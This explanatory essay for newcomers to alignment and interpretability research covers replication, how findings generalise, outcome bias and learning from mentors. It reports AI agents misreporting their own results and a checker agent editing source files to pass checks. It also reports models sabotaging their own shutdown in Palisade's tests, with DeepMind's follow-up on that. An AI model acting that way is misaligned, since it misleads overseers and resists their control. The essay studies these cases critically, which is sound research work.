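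Those figures assume no bugs. If 10% of experiments have a bug that always gives a positive, a second success with the same code raises the share only from 25% to 28%, because the bug will produce a positive again. It therefore helps to have someone else write the second version from a description of the method. If the experiment involves training a model, the rerun needs new training seeds as well as new questions.

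Repeating the experiment on a second model family is worth a day, because it tests whether the finding depends on one developer's data and design. In Wiryadi's project, the small drop in Indonesian appeared on both models, so it looks fairly solid, but his analysis of the probes' errors worked only on Llama. If he had used only Llama, his write-up would have been more exciting, but he would have known less about how far the result extended.

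Testing larger models comes last because it takes the most compute, but it can reverse a conclusion. Heap and colleagues found that random models scored relatively badly at the smallest sizes, and that the gap to trained models narrowed as the models grew. Earlier work on single-layer models had also found that the scores separated trained from random models well. Someone who ran the random control only on a tiny model would have concluded that the scores could be trusted.

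### What it means for a finding to generalise

People often say a finding "generalises" without saying which part of it they expect to see again. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another.

| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have a component that does the same job |
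| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | The component sits in a similar place, such as the same layer or the same relative depth |
| Relational | The component interacts with other parts of the model in the same way |
| Configurational | The component corresponds to a similar geometric structure in the weights or activations |

Trott considers a match on the functional axis the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. Matches on the other axes show more about how similar the mechanisms are, and a finding can carry over on one axis but fail on another.

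Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from other tokens. He looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. He measured each model at 16 points in training, all on a laptop.

At every model size, the heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

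The position of the strongest heads varied much more. There was little agreement between model sizes, and even among the smallest models, which differed only in their seed, these heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

Trott deliberately chose an easy case. The behaviour is simple, the models share their training data and basic design, and he measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. More complicated mechanisms may well vary more. If position varies even here, a newcomer shouldn't expect "layer 12" to carry over from one model to the next. A fair test of the steering vector on a second model would build a new vector there and search for a good layer on separate questions. If the new vector works, the result supports the functional claim, even if the best layer is different.

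### Re-executing thirty pieces of research

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code as well as reading their reports. AI agents had written 20 of them, of which ten tried to replicate known results and ten explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

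A separate AI agent checked the projects against a fixed list of questions. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check for reproducibility, which covered code that crashed, missing steps and numbers that came out differently. Eighty percent failed at least one check for coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the results.

Nearly every project had a flaw, but the study doesn't show that 90% of the findings were false. A project counted as flawed if it failed a single item in any of the checker's three runs. One of the items was redundant code, on which the human reviewers agreed with the checker only 30–40% of the time. On average, projects passed between 75% and 79% of the items.

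The most common coherence failure was reporting no error bars or significance tests, which happened in all 20 agent-written projects and four of the ten human ones.

In one case, an AI agent was replicating a well-known study of a circuit, a group of model components that together carry out a task. This circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A correct circuit should preserve most of the full model's preference for "Mary" when it runs alone. The agent's circuit scored −4.2% on this measure, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong name on average. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the original paper's conclusion during training.

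Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, even though in its own control test, disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as disabling random components. A third agent measured its main result on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave a better score, 0.72 instead of 0.66.

Newcomers now let agents write much of their code and often a first draft of the write-up, so these examples are relevant to their work. A person who reads only the agent's summary would miss all three problems.

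The automated checker was also imperfect. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed, but in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. The human comparison was also small. Three of the study's authors did all the reviews, with only one reviewing each project.

### Why few people replicate

The human reviewers in that study took an average of 3.35 hours to check a human-written repository. That is a small fraction of a two-week project, but few readers will spend that long checking a blog post.

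Someone who tried to rerun a small-model experiment from its published code would often be unable to finish. Bai and colleagues found that one published repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and that a notebook in another wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. The researcher who ran a rapid project could usually fix such problems in ten minutes. But a researcher who changes projects every two weeks may not remember a month later which settings produced the main plot.

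Replicators also get little credit. If the result holds, they have confirmed what readers already believed. If it fails, they may have to argue about whether they made a mistake. A newcomer who needs one impressive project for a job application has good reason to look for a new result instead of replicating an old one.

Some of this checking is getting easier. The automated checker typically took under half an hour on agent-written projects and about an hour on human ones. Expectations may be rising too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and it comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it surveys. Rerunning someone else's quick result can be better practice for a newcomer than producing another one, because the newcomer has a known number to aim for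 and a reason to find out why they missed it.

### Quick and small studies that held up

Some findings from very small models have held up in later work on other models. In 2021 and 2022, researchers first described induction heads in small models. These heads help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Trott notes that later work found them in models of various sizes, where they appear at similar relative depths and develop in similar ways. He suggests that they generalise well because their job is simple and directly useful for predicting the next token, which language models are trained to do. A small-model finding about something like this is probably more reliable than one about a subtle human concept such as sarcasm.

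Short investigations of large models can also hold up. In 2025 Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some leading models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they were told that requesting the next one would shut down their machine. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda led a brief follow-up, which they describe in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They recreated the situation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and began by reading its written reasoning. When the model didn't comply, its reasoning was typically about having to finish the maths task or save its progress. That suggested a more mundane explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority.

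The researchers tested this by changing the instructions, with 1,000 runs for each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. With no advance warning of the shutdown, the model complied 7% of the time. When the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. When the instructions also said that this took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when the researchers added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

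Another control removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the maths was finished, and the model again complied every time. The researchers then tried the clarified instructions on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and saw no resistance in 500 runs of each. The investigation needed no access to any model's internals.

A participant in one of BlueDot's one-week sprints repeated part of this in December 2025, using Palisade's code and 100 runs per condition on o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, the model sabotaged the shutdown in 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger experiment. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the sprint reproduced the behaviour but leaves some doubt about its rate. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, the model sabotaged the shutdown in none of the 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true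 rate of up to about 4%.

The narrow finding that clearer instructions stop the resistance in this setting has held up fairly well, though it isn't universal. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording had not eliminated the behaviour, and when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than DeepMind's. Palisade later found that some models still sometimes resisted even when told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions.

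The interpretation of the finding is more contested. One critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is showing exactly the reasoning that worries people, because staying on helps with almost any goal. On this view, an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning but doesn't remove it. Nanda replied that the results fit a model that is just trying to follow its instructions, and that he no longer saw this case as evidence of a general drive to survive, though it didn't rule one out. Palisade's researchers said they had never claimed the models had such a drive, and they also thought the models were mostly trying to complete the task.

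They added that it matters how hard someone searched before finding a behaviour, because a long enough search through prompts will turn up almost anything. Palisade found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt, but readers could not tell that from the result alone.

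## Learning about your own judgment from how projects turn out

A newcomer whose steering experiment produces a null result may conclude that they are bad at choosing ideas, or that they are good at it if the experiment succeeds. The outcome of one project is some evidence about their judgment, but much weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

### How many projects it takes

Suppose newcomers with weak judgment pick a good project, meaning one based on a correct idea, 30% of the time, and newcomers with strong judgment do so 50% of the time. (Both rates are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them.) If 100 newcomers from each group finish one project each, the weak group produces 30 good projects and the strong group 50. A newcomer with a good project therefore has a 50 in 80 chance, or 63%, of having strong judgment. The weak group also produces 70 bad projects and the strong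 group 50, so a newcomer with a bad project still has a 42% chance of having strong judgment.

Further projects add evidence slowly. Three good projects out of six, about three months' work, also give an estimate of 63%, because each failure offsets most of a success. Over six projects, a person with weak judgment does at least as well as a person with strong judgment about a third of the time. Thirteen good projects out of 26, about a year's work, would raise the estimate to 91%.

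A newcomer could also hold their record to the standard of an ordinary experiment, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The number of projects they need to tell a true rate of 50% from a known rate of 30% is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.2]² ≈ 44.

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.2 is the gap between the rates. Forty-four two-week projects take about 20 months.

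Showing that one's own judgment has improved is harder, because the newcomer then has to estimate the old rate as well as the new one. For a rise from 30% to 50%, with an average of 40%, the formula becomes

n = [(1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.2]² ≈ 93.

That means 93 projects before the improvement and 93 after it, or just over seven years of two-week projects.

Both formulas assume that projects are independent, that the success rate stays constant within each period, and that everyone agrees which projects were good. Real projects break all of these assumptions. For example, someone whose judgment is improving may choose harder problems and succeed less often, and the results of someone who borrows ideas from a mentor partly reflect the mentor's judgment. The number of projects needed also depends heavily on the size of the gap. If strong judgment meant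 70% good projects instead of 50%, about 11 projects would be enough, so a newcomer can hope to notice a very large difference within five months.

In practice a newcomer knows only what each experiment found, though so far we have assumed they know whether each idea was right. With 100 questions per condition, the steering experiment gives a positive result for 37% of right ideas and 5% of wrong ones. A person with strong judgment would therefore get a positive result in 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 21% of projects, and a person with weak judgment in 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 14.6%. The gap between their rates shrinks from 20 points to about 6.

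| What the newcomer learns from each project | Belief in own strong judgment after a success | After a failure | Projects needed to tell 50% from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the idea was right | 63% | 42% | 44 (20 months) |
| Result of a 294-question experiment | 61% | 44% | 75 (almost 3 years) |
| Result of a 100-question experiment | 59% | 48% | about 260 (10 years) |

After a null result from the smaller experiment, the newcomer should lower their belief in their own judgment from 50% to 48%, which is too small a drop to justify leaving the field. Asking three times as many questions is often easy, and it speeds up this kind of learning more than doing a few extra projects.

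These numbers describe how well a person can measure their judgment by counting successes, not how fast that judgment improves. People can get better at something long before they can prove it, especially if they look at why a project turned out as it did.

### What two weeks can grade

Researchers can clearly tell whether some of their decisions were right while the project is still running. A newcomer who thinks a bug is in the scorer can usually find out the same day. If they expected the data to take two days and it took five, their estimate was wrong. If they expected a rise of 10 points and measured 2, either the prediction or the measurement was wrong.

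Newcomers can also tell fairly quickly whether an experiment was well designed, as long as they don't judge the design by whether the idea worked. A good design gives results that distinguish between the main explanations, whichever way they come out. If a null result could equally mean a bug, too few questions or a false idea, the newcomer can see the same day that the experiment was poorly designed. Some faults take longer to notice. Google DeepMind's team saw the weakness in its autoencoder test only in hindsight.

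A newcomer can't learn in two weeks whether the problem they chose mattered. A steering vector that makes a model express uncertainty may work as planned and still be useless, if developers find an easier way to get the same behaviour or if the vector makes the model worse at everything else. The newcomer also can't learn in that time whether a direction would have led to useful results later, and if they drop it they will probably never find out.

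Early results can also mislead researchers about how well they choose topics. A newcomer who started working on sparse autoencoders early could have had a dozen successes that seemed to confirm the choice before anyone published the comparisons with ordinary probes and random models.

### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied how much a decision's result affects people's judgment of it. They gave 20 students written cases, such as one about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

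The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. In a later experiment, 40 people judged gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so the outcomes could not reflect hidden skill. When a gambler chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, they rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

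The last of the five experiments resembles a decision about whether to continue a project or change to another. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students, all taking a class on decision making, to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards. A red card would win both of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red card, which suggests that it has many.

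Participants trusted the worse decision-maker more. When both draws won, 13 of the 29 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them, and one became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

A later study replicated the finding. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart surgery cases to 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The gap between ratings after success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was still about 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error.

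Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, studied a situation closer to a mentor reviewing a newcomer. They asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to score six cases in which a trainee had failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. Each supervisor saw three cases in which the patient recovered anyway and three in which the patient came to harm. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The passing score in the Netherlands, where the study took place, is 6.

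About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, and they hardly mentioned the outcome. But they made more criticisms of that reasoning when the patient had done badly than when the patient had recovered, even though the trainee had made the same mistake in both cases. When the supervisors scored the trainee again after writing their comments, the scores didn't change. A mentor can therefore give feedback that is entirely about process and still be reacting to the result.

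These experiments apply only partly to research. Baron and Hershey didn't test how people judge their own decisions, though they suspected that the same bias would make people smug after good luck and too hard on themselves after bad luck. Their participants also knew the odds, so they learned nothing new from the outcome. A researcher doesn't know the odds, and Baron and Hershey accept that people can then learn something from outcomes over a series of similar decisions. A newcomer can reasonably move from 50% to 63% after a success, but the experiments give some reason to expect a larger move.

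### When more feedback doesn't help

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people learn something from the setting where they later use it. It calls the environment kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. Running more projects averages out the noise, but if the mismatch is systematic, it may just make a researcher more confident of a wrong conclusion.

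Their example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill, and he was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

Newcomers can bias results toward their own predictions by looking harder for bugs in the ideas they favour. Suppose someone gets null results at first from both a favourite idea and one they doubt, then spends three days looking for a bug in the favourite and drops the other. The favourite will succeed more often even if both ideas are equally good, and the newcomer will think they are good at picking ideas. Running the same positive control on both would remove much of this advantage.

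The settings can also differ because the newcomer learns on one kind of project and applies the lesson to another. For example, they might learn to spot ideas that produce a clear plot in two weeks, then rely on that skill to choose a problem to work on for a year.

Hogarth and colleagues also discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever hurt them once and so never correct a mistaken first impression. Suppose a method works on half of the problems that newcomers might try it on. If everyone gives it up after one failure, half will fail on their first try and go on believing that it doesn't work. The other half will try it again and eventually find problems where it fails.

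People may also learn too much from lucky successes. Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026), in *Learning in a noisy world*, showed 412 people the same message asking a seller for a discount, and told some that it had worked and others that it had failed. Those told it had worked rated it more informative about how to negotiate (3.46 versus 2.71 on a five-point scale) and felt more certain they knew why it had worked than the others did about why it had failed. Chen and colleagues predict that a lucky success will damage learning more than an unlucky failure, particularly at the start. So far they have published pilot studies and a plan for the main experiments.

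But if only 30% to 50% of projects are good, a success is somewhat more informative than a failure, so it moves even odds by 13 points while a failure moves them by 8. The participants in Chen and colleagues' planned experiment will also get two more trials whatever happens in the first. A newcomer who changes project after every failure doesn't get those extra trials, so an unlucky failure may well do them more lasting harm than a lucky success.

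The framework of kind and wicked environments comes from a conceptual paper, not an experiment on researchers. It helps newcomers look for ways their feedback could mislead them, but it doesn't show how often this happens in alignment research.

### Whether to trust a feeling about an idea

Experienced researchers often have a strong sense that one idea is promising and another is a dead end, but newcomers get these feelings too. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when such feelings deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions worked, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

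Their two conditions are that the environment contains reliable cues and that the person has enough chances to learn them. Fire commanders can meet both, since burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse and a commander sees many fires. Experts who forecast long-term political events don't meet the first. In the best-known study of their forecasts, they did no better than people who just read newspapers. In either case, confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right, because flimsy evidence can make someone very confident if it is consistent.

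Kahneman and Klein also argue that most professionals have real expertise in some parts of their work and not in others. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They may not notice when they move from a task they are good at to one they aren't. A researcher whose hunches about bugs are usually right has good reason to trust the next one, but that record doesn't justify trusting their hunches about research directions.

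*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well 25 human experts and several AI systems could predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a fine-tuned model that could look up papers was right 64.4% of the time, far more often than the experts. Over the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Leading models without fine-tuning did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which uses pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, also describes such outcomes as very hard to predict.

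The fine-tuned model's success suggests that the first condition holds at least partly, because an environment without reliable cues would have left it guessing too. The second condition is the problem. The model trained on 6,000 pairs, and someone who finishes 25 projects a year would need 240 years to see 6,000 outcomes. People can often learn from far fewer examples than a model needs, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty, but probably not by enough to make 25 outcomes a year look generous. (Benchmark scores are also the easy part. Neither study measures whether an idea was worth pursuing.)

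Published papers can give a newcomer more outcomes to learn from in a week of evenings than three years of projects would. The newcomer can read about two methods, write down which one they expect to perform better, and then look at the results. Someone whose true accuracy is 65% would need about 85 pairs to distinguish it from guessing, which is perhaps 15 hours of work at ten minutes a pair. Papers are a biased sample, since failed ideas rarely get published, and some reported results will be wrong.

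### Does fast feedback suit an early science?

Some alignment researchers doubt that practice built around feedback suits their field at all. One long online exchange began with a proposal to practise on hard physics puzzles with known answers. The aim was to find better ways of thinking, using the known answers to check whether they worked.

A critic replied that feedback works well when people know what they are aiming for and can check how close they are, as engineers usually can. In an early science, the hardest part is finding the right question. When Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he believed, like almost every other naturalist, that species never changed. The critic asked what feedback could have led him to an idea that he wasn't even considering. (Darwin did test smaller guesses, for instance about the rocks he would find, and the critic accepted that this may have sharpened his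 eye.)

The critic thought that insisting on feedback could do damage. Research on a badly understood question can involve years of confusion and produce few results. People who want quick, clear results will either avoid such questions or replace them with something they can measure. For example, a newcomer with two weeks might start by asking whether a model knows when it is deceiving someone and end up asking whether a probe can separate two lists of prompts.

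The proposal's author answered that the puzzles were meant as training, not as a way to run research. The author thought people were already drifting towards machine-learning projects with clear feedback, because it is easier to show that one is doing something real there. The training was meant to help people invent feedback for vaguer work. The author saw the main alternative as picking a direction, following it for years and hoping one's taste turned out to be good. The author would count the approach as failing if six months of work didn't produce exercises much better than physics puzzles.

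A third participant mostly agreed with the critic, because they had noticed that people who practise with tight feedback tend to choose trivial problems that somebody has already solved. But they also mentioned Michael Faraday, who constantly checked his ideas by experiment and was extremely good at finding new questions.

Nobody in the exchange had evidence from training researchers, and one great scientist on each side is weak evidence. The critic seems to be right about choosing questions, and the proposal's author about practising skills. Fast feedback on debugging or experiment design is unlikely to hurt anyone. The harm comes when a newcomer spends a year picking questions because they can be answered by the end of the following week, and comes to see those as the only real questions.

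Another objection to keeping score comes from a researcher who has argued that people who want to build new ideas should forget about probabilities, trust their own impressions and accept some embarrassing mistakes, even if their forecasts get worse for a while. Someone who cares mainly about their forecasting record can improve it by attempting only dull experiments. A newcomer can avoid this by using the record to look for mistakes and never showing off the score.

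### A prediction log for one project

Each project contains many smaller successes and failures, and a newcomer can learn from them by keeping a prediction log. Before each step, they write down what they expect, with a date and a probability. The date matters because people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. A newcomer who relies on memory will therefore think they expected most of what happened.

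Here is an invented log for ten working days on the steering project.

| Day | Prediction | Probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The happiness vector works in the new code by day 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 1 | All 294 unsteered answers are in by day 3 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 3 | Without the vector, the model admits doubt on 15–25% of questions | 70% | No, 6% | 0.49 |
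| 4 | A plain instruction raises the rate by at least 20 points | 90% | No, 7 points | 0.81 |
| 5 | The vector raises it by at least 10 points at one of five layers | 60% | No, 3 points | 0.36 |
| 5 | A random vector raises it by less than 3 points | 80% | Yes, 1 point | 0.04 |
| 6 | A vector of twice the strength raises it by at least 10 points | 50% | No, 4 points | 0.25 |
| 8 | With a corrected scorer, the unsteered rate is 15–25% | 70% | Yes, 21% | 0.09 |
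| 9 | On fresh questions, the vector raises the rate by at least 10 points | 50% | Yes, 11 points | 0.25 |
| 9 | The write-up is ready by day 10 | 80% | No, day 12 | 0.64 |

The last column is the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the first row that is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The average of this column is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. This newcomer scored 0.31, and got five predictions right when their probabilities implied seven.

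The failed predictions don't necessarily show that the newcomer is overconfident, because one bug explains all four that were about rates. On day 7 the newcomer discovered that the scorer counted an answer as doubt only if it contained the words "I'm not sure", so it had missed most of the other ways to admit doubt. The bug also took up two days, which probably explains the late write-up. If the four predictions about rates and the one about the write-up had come true, the score would have been 0.11.

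The ten predictions therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. If results within a project have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them are equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent results. Even ten independent predictions would be weak evidence, since a person whose probabilities were exactly right would still predict five or fewer of these correctly about 14% of the time.

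Prediction logs provide evidence faster than project outcomes. Suppose a newcomer is right only 60% of the time when they say 80%. Detecting this takes about 36 independent predictions. With ten predictions per project, all at 80%, and the same correlation, it takes 14 projects, or about six months. That is still long, but much less than 20 months, and the newcomer learns about something that can be graded within the project. Spreading the predictions over steps that don't share code or data helps.

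### Sorting the causes afterwards

The post-mortem matters more than the score. One experienced mentor suggests asking whether each surprise came from luck, execution or judgment. These are easy to confuse, so it helps to ask what the newcomer would have had to change to get a different result. The cause was mostly luck if the same plan, carried out the same way, could easily have gone differently. It was execution if the plan was sensible but the newcomer made a mistake in carrying it out, and judgment if another plan looked better given what the newcomer knew at the time.

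In the log, the day 9 prediction that the vector would raise the rate by at least 10 points came true partly through luck. The measured increase was 11 points, but with 294 questions per condition the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 18, so the prediction could easily have failed. The narrow scorer was an execution error.

The newcomer made the judgment error on day 4. They were 90% sure that a plain instruction, used as a positive control, would raise the rate by 20 points, but the rate rose by only 7. This suggested a problem with the questions or the scoring, yet they went on to test six versions of the vector. Without the log, they might have remembered only that the scorer had a bug, and learned to write better scorers instead of the more useful lesson, which is to stop when a control fails.

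Predictions that came true need the same treatment. The newcomer was right that a random vector would barely change the rate, but the broken scorer would probably have hidden a real change as well, so they should run that control again. Baron and Hershey point out that people don't usually investigate decisions that turned out well, and a newcomer with a positive result is likely to skip the post-mortem for the same reason.

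People can misuse this sorting by putting their failures down to luck and their successes down to judgment. Thinking harder may not fix this, since the medical supervisors kept to their scores after writing detailed comments. A better check is to show a colleague the plan and the log up to the end of day 4, without revealing how the project ended, and ask what they would do next. If the colleague would stop and read the outputs, the newcomer made a judgment error. If the colleague would have carried on too, the newcomer probably shouldn't blame themselves much for the lost days.

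## Using the verdicts of mentors, reviewers and readers

A newcomer may need years of project outcomes to learn how good their judgment is, but an experienced researcher can give an opinion on an idea in ten minutes. So most newcomers rely on what mentors, reviewers and readers think. Those opinions are noisier than they sound, and how much they help depends a lot on what the newcomer asks.

### Mentors as labelled examples

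Nanda compares developing research judgment to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with data. Doing research supplies that data slowly, much like reinforcement learning, where a system acts and only later gets a reward. Asking a mentor is more like supervised learning, where the system is shown the right answer to each example immediately. Judgment takes years to develop but very little time to use, so a researcher can benefit from much of a mentor's judgment in one meeting.

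Nanda's main exercise is to predict the mentor's answer before asking. For example, a newcomer who can't decide whether to test a steering vector at more layers or read more outputs writes down which option they expect the mentor to choose and why, then asks. If the mentor chooses the other one, the newcomer tries to work out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't, and paraphrases the mentor's reasoning until the mentor accepts the summary.

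Researchers in Nanda's mentoring programme work in pairs and meet him for an hour and a half a week. Someone who asks five questions a week gets about 250 answers a year, ten times the number of outcomes they would get from two-week projects.

A newcomer who learns from a mentor's verdicts may learn to predict the mentor instead of learning to be right, so it matters how reliable those verdicts are. Nanda says that experienced researchers' judgment is often excellent but not flawless, and he claims only a decent hit rate for his own intuitions.

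### How often experienced researchers agree

The most direct evidence from alignment research comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge research proposals. To build the test, the researchers first had to find out how well people agree about proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for four-month projects, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model gets better at attacking a monitoring system after seeing records of its own time inside that system. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers independently scored each proposal and stated their confidence, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

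To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues took a researcher who had scored one proposal above another and checked whether the two researchers in the other pair preferred the same one. Those two had not heard the first researcher's discussion. If ties are excluded, guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
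| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but that comparison changes both the confidence level and whether the researchers had discussed their judgments. Over all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strong-confidence judgments it rose from 59% to 68%, but even if the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 27% of the time. The table better supports asking people how confident they are, since strong-confidence judgments did far better than medium-confidence ones after discussion.

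The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often nobody in the other discussion group had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took each proposal's score from one of the two researchers in the other group, chosen at random, and checked which proposal scored higher. The higher-scoring proposal was the one the original researcher preferred in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

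The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others scored close to chance. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model matches those two people's preferences.

The 77% figure also leaves out close calls. When the study included them, agreement was about half. That lower figure is more relevant to a newcomer who asks a mentor to choose between two decent ideas, since the newcomer hasn't filtered out the close calls.

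One critic objected that nobody had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between people and models, and more time might well raise agreement. But mentors often spend no longer on an idea they hear in a weekly meeting, so the low agreement figures may be realistic for that sort of advice.

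Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 32% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A newcomer can help prevent the first kind of disagreement by sending the mentor a clear half-page description of the proposal beforehand, including the closest earlier work.

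### Agreement without accuracy

TASTE has no right answers, because nobody carried out the proposals. Agreement puts some limits on accuracy, but only with an extra assumption. If two researchers are each right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53% then means that each adviser is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. Advice can therefore be useful even when advisers agree only slightly more than half the time. But researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same people will share some mistakes, and they could agree 77% of the time while being right only half the time.

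Studies with known results are less encouraging. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 25 experts compared pairs of ideas, with five experts on each of five topics. Most had published on their topic. The majority choice was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, though with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. That range is below the roughly 72% expected from a majority of five if each expert were right 62% of the time and their mistakes were independent.

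Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of consensus. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with theirs 69% of the time. The study also picked out the best expert on each topic afterwards, and those five people got 60% right. Coin-tossers picked the same way would do at least as well, since the luckiest of five would get about 69% right over nine pairs, the average number per topic.

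The experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one, and a newcomer with an elaborate method may get undeserved praise for the same reason. But the test was hard, because both ideas in each pair came from the research literature and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. A mentor may do much better at telling a sensible idea from one with an obvious flaw, which is often what a beginner needs.

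### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took 43 already-rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from researchers and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assigned each idea at random to an experienced researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 reviewers, who had not rated the original ideas, then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

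The early ratings barely predicted the later ones. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. For how well the method would work, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.17. A moderate link could still exist, since with 19 ideas the 95% interval around 0.16 runs from about −0.32 to 0.57. Noise in both sets of ratings would also make any link look weaker than it is.

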